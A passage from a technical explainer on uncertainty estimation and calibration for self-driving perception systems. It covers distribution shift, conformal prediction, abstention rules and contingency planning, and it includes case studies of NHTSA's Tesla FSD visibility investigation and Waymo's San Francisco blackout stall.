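| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling helped, but its advantage shrank as the distortion grew, because engineers had chosen the temperature on undistorted images. Ensembles performed best under distortion. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original at moderate and strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage didn't come from size alone. Five networks were enough to get most of the gain.

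Even the ensembles could be badly overconfident on classes of data absent from their training. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then added DNA from other classes to the test data. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, the best method was right less than 65% of the time. On a task of predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling worsened calibration under shift.

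Hekler and colleagues found that distortion that raised the ECE of older networks lowered it in newer ones. Shift generally raises a network's confidence relative to its accuracy, so an underconfident network moves towards good calibration as images get worse. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence. For a recent network called EVA, scaling improved calibration on ordinary test data but left the ECE 1.8 percentage points higher than no scaling at the second-strongest level of distortion, and 3.4 points higher at the strongest. The unscaled network's good result looks like two errors cancelling out, which an engineer shouldn't count on.

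Training methods may reduce the problem. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a method that had a lower ECE than most competing methods at every strength of distortion on two collections of small photographs. But these were artificial distortions of ordinary pictures, and roads can change in ways that no blur filter reproduces.

### What happens to conformal coverage

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when conditions change, but it keeps producing sets of answers as before.

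In the earlier example, engineers asked for 80% coverage, and the resulting threshold admitted every class with a softmax value of at least 0.35. If they calibrated in clear weather, coverage in fog is the share of foggy images in which the true class reaches 0.35. That share might be 60%, and the car cannot detect the drop. If fog spreads the probability evenly over the four classes, none reaches 0.35 and the set is empty, which at least indicates a problem. If fog makes the network confidently label a pedestrian "other", the set is {other} and looks as certain as any set in clear weather.

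A simple limit applies to the loss. The total variation distance $d$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. "The set contains the right answer" is an event, so

$$P_{\text{new}}\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-d$$

If $d$ is 0.05, a 90% guarantee becomes an 85% guarantee. But nobody knows $d$ for next winter's camera images. To measure the loss of coverage, engineers would need labelled images from the new conditions, and if they had those, they could calibrate on them directly.

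Adding foggy images to the calibration set restores the coverage guarantee only on average across all images. Engineers who need coverage in fog have to calibrate on foggy images separately, as they would for a rare class, and be able to tell at run time whether it is foggy.

### Does the score put errors below correct answers?

Researchers have proposed many scores for failure ranking, but for years they evaluated each family of scores with its own tests. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared the families on one set of tests. The scores included the plain softmax score, several scores from Monte Carlo dropout, extra outputs trained to predict errors, and the Mahalanobis distance from the training data. The images included small photographs, wildlife-camera pictures and tissue slides, with and without distribution shift.

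Their measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the error rate among the predictions that remain after the system rejects the least confident ones, averaged over every possible cut-off. Lower is better, and a method can improve its score by making fewer errors or by giving its errors lower confidence than its correct predictions.

None of the specialised methods beat the plain softmax score across the range of realistic shifts. With a Vision Transformer trained on 100 classes of small photographs, softmax scored 1.4% on ordinary test images and the Mahalanobis distance scored 2.1%, where lower is better. On new varieties of familiar classes, such as an unfamiliar breed of a known animal, softmax scored 7.0% and Mahalanobis 15.8%. Mahalanobis did better on images from classes the network had never seen, with 21.9% against 23.8% for softmax. On the wildlife pictures, an add-on that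 predicts errors scored 14.3%, against 6.2% for softmax.

The tests also cast doubt on the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. In theory, mutual information should work best on new classes, which the model was not trained on. Jaeger and colleagues found no such advantage.

Rounding can make a good softmax score much less useful. Very confident predictions have scores so close to 1 that a computer rounds many of them to exactly 1, which erases their order. For the Vision Transformer on ten classes of photographs, the AUROC was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with the usual 32 bits, and 69.3% with 16 bits. This matters for vehicles because their computers often run networks at reduced precision to save time. Applying a temperature before the softmax avoids most of the rounding.

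These results concern classifiers. A detector that overlooks a pedestrian leaves no score to rank.

### Driving models that work with language

Some recent driving systems use vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. Their reliability estimates have done much worse than those of image classifiers. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on four sets of questions about driving, using clean images and images with added glare, fog, motion blur or lens obstruction. The paper used models with at most about 10 billion parameters because a car needs quick answers.

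On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests, five models answered between 46% and 56% correctly on clean images. The AUROC of their uncertainty scores ranged from 49% to 57%, so the scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones. DriveFusionQA, which its developers had tuned for driving questions, had the lowest ECE (13.5%), meaning its confidence was the closest of the five to its average accuracy. It also had the lowest AUROC (49%), so its uncertainty score was no better than chance at identifying its errors. The comparison is slightly uneven because Mammen and colleagues calculated AUROC from a separate score that accounts for how much the relevant parts of the image contributed to the answer.

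Ranking was better on clean images in a second set of questions, about objects in street scenes from Boston and Singapore, but it could deteriorate quickly when the images were corrupted. Glare cut one model's accuracy from 42% to 30% and raised its ECE from 50% to 63%. Another model's AUROC fell from 65% to 52% under glare. DriveFusionQA became slightly more accurate in every corrupted condition while its AUROC fell, so stable accuracy doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty score still works.

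A vision-language model can also state its confidence in words or numbers, but that confidence may depend little on the reasoning it is meant to rate. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this with a general-purpose model that wrote out what it perceived and how it reasoned, then rated its confidence in each from 0 to 10. Varying parts of the written account hardly changed the distribution of the vision rating in roughly 64% to 73% of cases. In a version of the model trained for better calibration, the figure was 70% to 79%, so the training made the rating even less sensitive to the account that was supposed to justify it. Such a model may have learned how often it is right on a type of question without learning to recognise which particular answers are wrong. These weren't driving tests, but a driving model that rates itself in the same way could have the same fault.

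The wording of a request can also affect a model's confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) studied models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. It reduced calibration error across models and tasks by combining the confidence scores from several rewordings of the same instruction. This is an easy improvement, but it also means that a single score depends partly on phrasing that has nothing to do with the task.

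### An unusual input is not the same as a wrong answer

Many warning systems look for inputs unlike the training data, on the assumption that a network makes most of its errors on them. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They used 54 cases, pairing each of two networks with 27 collections of unusual images. Since they knew which images were unusual, they could work out exactly which ones a perfect detector would reject and count how many of the network's errors it would catch.

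When the unusual images belonged to entirely new classes, a perfect detector of unusual images still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. The detector did worse when the unusual images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered to fool the network. It also rejected many correct answers. At one level of brightening, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so rejecting all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for each error.

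The 7% probably overstates how well the detector would work on a road, because these tests contain a much larger share of unusual images. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of ordinary images and on every image of a new class. A perfect detector of unusual inputs would miss about 5% of the errors if half the images were of new classes, but about 98% if only one in 1,000 were. Such detectors may still be useful, because the rare errors on strange objects may be the most dangerous ones, and a count of errors gives them no extra weight.

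Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a warning system by whether it rejects wrong predictions. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard and points out that the training data usually contain images that the network gets wrong. Guérin's team found 127 such images among the 50,000 used to train one of their networks. When they left out the misclassified images while fitting a warning system, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

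Aircraft engineers have begun to monitor operating conditions, inputs and model errors separately. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built three checks for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first compares the aircraft's position and angle with the conditions the system is designed for, the second looks for images with unusual brightness, colour or detail, and the third examines the network's internal features for signs of a mistake. Dario and colleagues argue that a check based on internal features can't distinguish an unusual image from an ordinary one that the network has misread. They also found that only 64% of the 12,212 training images in their source collection met the system's stated operating conditions, so an image can resemble the training data and still fall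 outside the conditions the system is designed for.

### Why evidential networks cannot learn their own ignorance

The problem with the loss of evidential networks goes beyond one formula. Suppose a certain kind of blurred figure has a true probability $p$ of being a pedestrian. An ordinary network outputs one number $q$ and is trained with a loss $\ell(q,y)$, where $y$ is the label. With the standard choice of loss, the average is lowest only when $q=p$. Such a loss is called strictly proper.

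An evidential network instead outputs a distribution $Q$ over possible values of $q$. The distribution should be wide after a few training examples and narrow after many. Engineers can score it in two obvious ways:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\bigl[\ell(q,y)\bigr] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \ell\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}[q],\,y\bigr)$$

The left-hand loss is an average over the values in $Q$. An average is lowest when all the weight is on the best value, so the network minimizes this loss by putting all the weight on $q=p$, which indicates no ignorance. The right-hand loss depends only on the mean of $Q$, so wide and narrow distributions with the same mean have the same loss. Neither loss encourages the network to match the width of $Q$ to the amount of relevant training data.

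*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed that the losses proposed for networks that predict a distribution over probabilities do not reward a faithful representation of the network's ignorance. A follow-up, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), concludes that there seems to be no strictly proper loss for this purpose. This is probably because training compares the predicted distribution with a label and never with a probability. A network can still output a measure of its ignorance if engineers supply a prior, an assumption about what is plausible before any data, but that measure then depends partly on the assumption.

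The defence of evidential scores is that they may still rank images usefully. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, describe the scores as relative, not absolute. An engineer might reasonably use them to decide which of two images is less familiar.

### When the prediction and the estimate fail together

As with the electric scooter, a gap in the training data can make both a prediction and its reliability estimate wrong, and the test data may not reveal the problem. Suppose the people who labelled the images routinely overlooked pedestrians half-hidden by parked vans. The network learns to classify such scenes as empty. If the same people labelled the held-out images, the calibration test counts each missed pedestrian as a correct answer, and the network can get an excellent ECE.

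Gaps that affect both a detector and its reliability estimate can cause most of the misses that go unflagged. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the estimate flags 99% of those misses, the car misses one pedestrian in 100,000 without a warning. But if a tenth of the misses come from shared gaps, and the estimate flags only half of those and still flags 99% of the rest, the share of misses without a warning is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, or about one pedestrian in 17,000. The shared gaps then cause 10% of all misses but about 85% of the unflagged ones. Even if the estimate flagged every ordinary miss, the unflagged share would fall only from 5.9% to 5%.

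Using several networks doesn't solve this if they learned from the same images. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, measured how much five object detectors disagreed about stop signs, mostly in simulation. Fog and low sun affected the detectors most, and greater distance also made them less reliable. The detectors included several designs, but all five had learned from the same public image collection.

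The study's method sets any score below 0.20 to zero, then takes the mean and standard deviation of the five detectors' scores. If four detectors give a road sign 0.9 and one misses it, the standard deviation is 0.36, which clearly indicates disagreement. If all five miss it, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, as they would be on a road with no sign. The researchers could identify such cases because they knew where the sign was, but a car relying on the detectors would not have that information.

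### The rule of three

Even without shared gaps, engineers would struggle to prove that a very confident prediction is almost never wrong. Suppose the claim is that a detector is wrong only once in a million times when it is confident. Let $p$ be the true error rate among confident predictions. If engineers check $n$ independent cases, the chance of finding no errors is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, they set this chance to 5%:

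$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when $p$ is small. The result is called the rule of three. After $n$ independent cases with no failures, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, because any higher rate would have produced no failures less than 5% of the time.

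A clean record of 1,000 cases therefore supports only a claim of about one error in 330. The once-in-a-million claim needs 3 million cases, and more if any errors turn up:

| Claimed error rate | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

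Some of these numbers are achievable. Sicking and colleagues give the example of a factory that wants fewer than one in 10,000 products to leave with a defect that its automatic inspection missed. Workers could recheck 30,000 products by hand.

For a car, 3 million is only a minimum. The cases must be independent, which consecutive video frames are not. If a pedestrian stays in view for three seconds and the camera records ten frames a second, the 30 frames count as closer to one case than to 30, so the engineers may need 90 million frames. Only confident predictions count, so they need even more frames if the detector is often unsure. Each case also needs a correct label. If human labellers make one mistake in 1,000, 3 million cases will produce about 3,000 apparent errors to investigate. The same arithmetic applies to miles driven without a crash.

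The test is also hard to pass. A detector whose error rate is exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of handling 3 million cases without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would need an error rate of about one in 28 million. Passing also supports the claim only for the mix of conditions in the test. If the claim has to hold separately at night, in fog and for people in wheelchairs, each needs its own 3 million cases.

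### When an imperfect estimate still helps

Reliability estimates can still be useful, because an engineer can use a score without believing its numerical value. How much the car benefits depends mostly on failure ranking. Suppose a classifier is wrong 5% of the time, and the scores of its right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The engineers set a cut-off that rejects 10% of the correct answers. With an AUROC of 90%, typical of the ordinary test images in the comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, the cut-off also rejects about 70% of the errors, and the error rate among the remaining answers falls from 5% to 1.7%. With an AUROC of 55%, typical of the driving theory questions, it rejects almost as many answers in total but only about 13% of the errors, and the error rate falls only to 4.8%.

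Engineers can also check this kind of benefit with reasonable effort. If they collect 200 independent errors and the estimate flagged 70% of them, that figure is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. This takes far less work than collecting 3 million clean cases because the claim is much more modest.

Ranking predictions by estimated reliability is most useful when the predictor's errors come mainly from kinds of blur, distance or ambiguity that also appeared in the test data, and when the car can still drive acceptably if it treats some correct answers as doubtful. It helps much less with errors that the network makes with full confidence, such as those involving a type of road user that nobody labelled. To catch these errors, the car needs information from outside the network, for example from a different sensor.

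A cut-off can also fail while the ranking it depends on stays good. The earlier detector scored its correct answers at 0.99 and its errors at 0.97, with a cut-off at 0.98. If fog lowers every score by 0.03, the ranking is still perfect, but the car now rejects everything. Engineers can watch for this without labels by tracking the share of predictions that fall below the cut-off. A sudden rise means that conditions have changed. A steady share is weaker evidence that the network is still reliable, since a network that gives its wrong answers high scores would also produce one.

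## What should a vehicle do when its model reports doubt?

A reliability estimate makes a car safer only if the car behaves differently when the estimate is low. The simplest response is abstention, in which the system does not act on a prediction and passes the case to a fallback, such as a simpler backup system, a second sensor or a person. Engineers have to decide how much doubt should trigger abstention by weighing the consequences of a mistake against those of abstaining.

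### Chow's rule and the risk-coverage curve

C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, derived the best rule for a classifier in 1957 and analysed its trade-offs in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs $C_e$, abstaining costs $C_r$, and a right answer costs nothing. If the top answer has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_e$. The system should therefore abstain when

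$$p < 1-\frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If a misread postal address costs a dollar and a manual check costs ten cents, the machine should abstain and request a manual check whenever its confidence in a reading is below 90%. Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of abstentions, provided the machine's probabilities are correct.

Engineers often don't know in advance how heavily to penalize errors and abstentions, so they compare all the possible cut-offs. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. Plotting risk against coverage for every cut-off gives the risk-coverage curve. The pedestrian detector from the temperature-scaling example, tested on 1,000 images, gives three points on such a curve. The last column assumes a penalty of 1 for an error and 0.3 for an abstention.

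| Images accepted | Coverage | Errors | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 164 | 16.4% | 164 |
| The 900 most confident | 90% | 129 | 14.3% | 129 + 30 = 159 |
| The 600 most confident | 60% | 60 | 10.0% | 60 + 120 = 180 |

Rejecting the 100 least confident images gives the lowest loss. Chow's rule leads to this choice if the probabilities are good. Here the rule rejects images with confidence below 70%. After temperature scaling, the three groups of images have confidences of 91%, 75% and 67%, so the detector rejects only the last group. Before scaling, the confidences were 99%, 90% and 80%, and the same rule would reject nothing. The curve is the same in both cases because scaling doesn't change the order of the images. An engineer with only a good ranking can still find the point with the lowest loss by measuring errors on test images, but that cut-off is valid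 only while conditions resemble the test.

In a post office, a clerk can deal with rejected addresses while the rest of the mail keeps moving. A car can't set a doubtful case aside in this way, and some of its mistakes are worse than others.

### When to brake for a possible pedestrian

Suppose that failing to brake for a pedestrian costs 1,000, braking for nobody costs 10, and the two correct actions cost nothing. If the probability of a pedestrian is $p$, continuing has an expected loss of $1000p$ and braking has an expected loss of $10(1-p)$. Braking is better when

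$$1000p > 10(1-p) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p > \frac{10}{1010} \approx 1\%$$

The car should therefore brake even when the detector gives a 98% probability that the road is empty. Suppose the detector reports a 0.5% probability of a pedestrian in a kind of scene where one is actually present 5% of the time.

| | Expected loss of continuing | Expected loss of braking |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the reported 0.5% | 5 | 9.95 |
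| Calculated from the true 5% | 50 | 9.5 |

The car continues because 5 is less than 9.95, but its true expected loss is 50, compared with 9.5 if it had braked. An error of 4.5 percentage points, which would look small on a calibration chart, makes the loss about five times as large. A much larger error may do no harm. If the detector reports 40% when the truth is 95%, the car brakes either way. Calibration matters most close to the threshold, which for an emergency brake is near zero.

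Engineers could catch this fault on familiar roads with little data. If the detector reports a 0.5% chance of a pedestrian in each of 100 independent scenes but the true rate is 5%, the chance that at least one scene contains a pedestrian is over 99%. Evidence on calibration under changed conditions suggests that the fault would be harder to catch in scenes unlike the test data.

Engineers resist the 1% threshold because 99 of every 100 stops made at a probability of exactly 1% are unnecessary. Uber's engineers delayed hard braking for a similar reason before the Tempe crash. The harm of a false stop also depends on the road. On a motorway, where a sudden stop could cause a rear-end collision, it might be 100 instead of 10. The threshold then rises to 100/1,100, or about 9%, so continuing at a true probability of 5% becomes the right choice.

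### Why a moving car can't abstain for free

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show the danger of stopping. In Arizona and Florida, Teslas stopped on busy freeways and other vehicles hit them. Driver assistance was active in both crashes, according to TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*, which relied on crash reports that the news site Electrek matched to the incidents. Nobody has established why the cars stopped. They may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or the systems may have stopped the cars because the drivers had fallen asleep or become ill.

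Handing control to the driver takes time. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) and the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take control. The car covers 150 metres in those five seconds and about another 64 while braking hard, so the driver needs a warning at least 214 metres before the hazard. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, the camera can't detect the hazard that early. The system has to warn the driver about the fog itself, or slow to about 16 metres per second so that the same driver could stop within 100 metres.

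Driverless cars have no driver to alert, so their operators employ remote staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how this works at the largest US robotaxi company. A car sends a specific question, a person answers it, and the car can use or reject the advice. Remote staff don't watch the cars continuously or steer them. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

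The signal takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way to staff in the US and 250 milliseconds to staff abroad. At 20 metres per second, a car covers 10 metres during the round trip to an overseas centre, and more while the person looks and decides. Remote help therefore suits a car that has stopped or can wait, and is of little use in an emergency.

Other operators have similar arrangements. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collected answers from seven US companies. Several said their cars look for a safe place to stop, typically at the side of the road, if remote staff can't respond in time. None would disclose how often its cars need help, which is the figure an engineer would want first because it shows how close the system is to its limit.

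People can also be wrong. All seven companies assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Chow's rule assumes a fixed penalty for abstaining. If the fallback sometimes makes the same mistake as the predictor, that penalty has to include part of the penalty for an error.

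### Slowing down, leaving room and keeping options open

A car can respond to doubt without stopping completely. It can slow down, leave more space around an object its model is unsure about, or put off a lane change. These graded responses are less disruptive than a full stop and also make the system less sensitive to inaccurate probabilities.

Add a third option to the braking example. Suppose slowing down costs 2 if the road is empty and 100 if a pedestrian is there, since the car is then less likely to hit the person and would do so at a lower speed. Comparing the expected losses gives two thresholds:

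- below about 0.2%, the car should continue
- between 0.2% and 7.4%, it should slow down
- above 7.4%, it should brake

The detector that reports 0.5% when the truth is 5% now makes the car slow down, which is also the best action at 5%. The expected loss is 6.9 instead of 50, although the detector is as badly calibrated as before. The benefit depends on the invented losses, but in general a mild precaution is worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities, so an error in the reported probability is less likely to lead the car to the wrong action.

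A planner can handle doubt about an object's position well by leaving more room around the object. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that enlarges each obstacle according to how uncertain its location is. If a cyclist's distance from the kerb is uncertain, the car passes wider or waits behind. This slows the car a little at every obstacle whose position is in doubt, and on a crowded street the enlarged obstacles may leave no path at all.

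When a vehicle's model is unsure what another road user will do, the vehicle should plan for several outcomes. The survey *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reactive planning from proactive planning. A reactive planner follows its normal path until it detects a problem, such as a car in the next lane cutting in, and then switches to a fallback such as a hard stop. A proactive planner computes several futures at once. Its plan begins with a stretch of driving that works for all of them, then splits into a branch for each outcome. Near a crossing hidden by a parked van, the car drives the shared stretch slowly enough to stop if someone steps out, so it doesn't have to decide whether anyone is there until it can see.

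Reactive and proactive planners use reliability estimates differently. A reactive planner must treat the cut-in as certain before it switches to a fallback, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that a designer might have it do so once the probability passes 95%. They warn that this rule is only as good as the probability's calibration. A proactive planner plans for both outcomes whether the probability is 30% or 70%, so the exact number matters less, but it needs more computation. The survey also found that designers mostly handle internal faults, such as a dead sensor, reactively, and increasingly handle interactions with other drivers proactively. Formal guarantees are common for physical hazards, but designers still rely mainly on testing for unfamiliar objects.

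### Doubt that would not change the plan

Chen and colleagues argue that most systems respond to the amount of doubt, when it matters more whether resolving that doubt would lead to a better plan. A detector may report high uncertainty about a distant object that the car will never approach, and the plan would be the same whatever the object was. It may also report high confidence about something close to the car's path, where a small error would be dangerous.

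Decision theorists call this the value of information. It is the expected loss of the best action now, minus the expected loss if the truth were known before acting. In the original two-action example, knowing the truth would reduce the loss to zero, so the value is the smaller of $1000p$ and $10(1-p)$.

| Probability of a pedestrian | Entropy | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 9.9 |
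| 50% | 1 bit | 5 |

Extra information is worth about twice as much at a probability of 1% as at 50%, even though entropy is greatest at 50%. At 1%, braking and continuing are about equally good choices. At 50%, the car should brake anyway, so more information could only prevent an unnecessary stop. If the detected figure is behind a concrete barrier, the information is worth nothing at any probability.

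Chen and colleagues' system, SIGMA, applies this idea to a car that can consult a larger, slower model over a network. SIGMA first lists several plausible versions of the scene, varying what and where the doubtful objects are. It then runs the car's planner in each version and scores the resulting paths for length, time, smoothness and collision risk. From these scores it estimates how much the plan would improve if the doubt were resolved. The car consults the larger model only if the expected gain justifies the delay, and its own planner keeps control throughout. When there isn't enough capacity for every request, SIGMA puts those with the greatest expected gain first.

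In the CARLA driving simulator, SIGMA made 50% fewer unnecessary requests to the larger model than a system that consulted it at fixed intervals. Routes succeeded over 6% more often, and in scenes with moving obstacles the car finished up to 26% sooner. But fixed intervals are a weak baseline, and a simulator only contains the kinds of object its programmers put in.

SIGMA can vary only the doubtful objects that the detector has noticed, a limit that better simulation would not remove. If the detector confidently mistakes a pedestrian for part of a shadow, no version of the scene contains the pedestrian and the expected gain is zero. Filtering requests by their effect on the plan works well for removing pointless ones, but it does not help with dangers that the detector has no doubt about.

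### Tesla: warnings that came late or not at all

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it constantly and take over when it fails. In mid-2021 Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also added a degradation detection system, meant to warn the driver when the cameras can't see properly.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of about 2.4 million vehicles on October 17, 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. This is the last stage before the agency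 closes a case or presses for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

The alleged defect is that the system fails to detect poor visibility and to warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These concerns are based on the available crash data, and NHTSA has not made a final finding of a defect.

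Tesla started work on an update to the system on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or to which cars, and its concerns include the updated version. It is also examining six more recent incidents.

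On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, due by August 12. The agency asks in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and then to alert the driver, and what confidence threshold triggers each alert. It asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed the chime. It also asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether this made the system miss more real hazards.

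Several of NHTSA's questions concern two components called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. NHTSA requests the size of their training data and their classification thresholds, which suggests that Tesla trained at least part of the system on examples. This doesn't show that the warnings come from the driving model's own estimate of its reliability. NHTSA has also asked Tesla to describe how the detection works.

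Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Its contents are not public, but Electrek infers that it almost certainly shows radar catching hazards that the cameras miss. To deal with glare, Tesla processes camera data with a method it calls direct photon counting. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that this method eliminates the problem, and the agency has asked for the test results. As of December 5, 2026, NHTSA had neither announced a recall nor closed the case, and Tesla had not published a reply.

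The nine crashes can't be used to estimate how often the warning fails, because if the system warned a driver in time and the driver slowed down, there was no crash to investigate. The sample therefore consists largely of failures. The crashes do show what happens when doubt goes unreported. NHTSA says the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to step in. Tesla's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, warns that low visibility can significantly degrade performance, but the company also posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believed the post would have had little reason to look for trouble without an alert.

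The driver and the cameras may also fail together. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, Tesla's manual says that camera-based driver monitoring doesn't work if sunglasses hide the eyes. Low sun could therefore dazzle the road cameras and, if the driver puts on sunglasses, weaken one of the checks on the driver who is supposed to take over. NHTSA has not reported that this happened in any of the nine crashes.

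### Waymo: a queue of requests in a blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Many of the roughly 1,000 Waymo robotaxis in the city stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and the company suspended service that evening, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported.

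*Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but the outage also caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Experts had first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to remote staff. Waymo had set up the checks as a precaution when it was running fewer cars.

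A Waymo manager told city supervisors that the cars mostly coped early in the blackout, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By evening they were meeting more dark traffic signals and sending more requests than staff could handle. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some of the stopped cars may have been stuck behind other traffic, including other robotaxis.

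The delays spread to emergency services. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco reported three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and waited 53 minutes for an answer at least once. The hotline was there to get stalled cars cleared, but it was overloaded at the same time as the service that was supposed to keep cars from stalling.

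A queue of requests for remote assistance can form suddenly. If 1,000 cars share 70 remote assistants and each request takes one minute to answer, the assistants can handle at most 70 requests a minute.

| Driving time between one car's requests | Requests per minute if nobody had to wait | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 48 | about 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 91 | about 4 minutes |
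| 5 minutes | 167 | about 9 minutes |

When the cars ask twice as often, the time they spend stopped rises roughly fourfold because the staff can't keep up. The staff can answer 70 questions a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars can get an answer only about every 14 minutes. If a car drives for 10 of those minutes, it stands still for the other 4. Waymo has not published how often its cars asked, how long each answer took or how many staff were on duty that evening, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

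Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that the company may have lacked a good way to sort and assign requests once they exceeded capacity. He also notes that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately would miss this. Smith also objects that a vehicle that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, has arguably not reached a safe stopped state.

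Waymo has not said whether the requests came from a learned reliability estimate, a fixed rule about dark signals or some mixture, but the queue would have been the same in any case. Each request may have been sensible by itself, since a wrong move at a busy intersection could kill someone and a confirmation normally takes moments. But the blackout led hundreds of cars to request confirmation for the same reason within the same few hours, and the fallback was sized for scattered, unrelated requests and couldn't handle them.

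### Missed doubt and excess doubt

Making a warning more sensitive reduces missed dangers but causes more needless alarms. Only an estimate that better separates dangerous situations from safe ones can reduce both errors. This is why NHTSA asked Tesla for counts of false alarms as well as missed detections. A low rate of false braking would be little improvement if Tesla had achieved it by ignoring glare.

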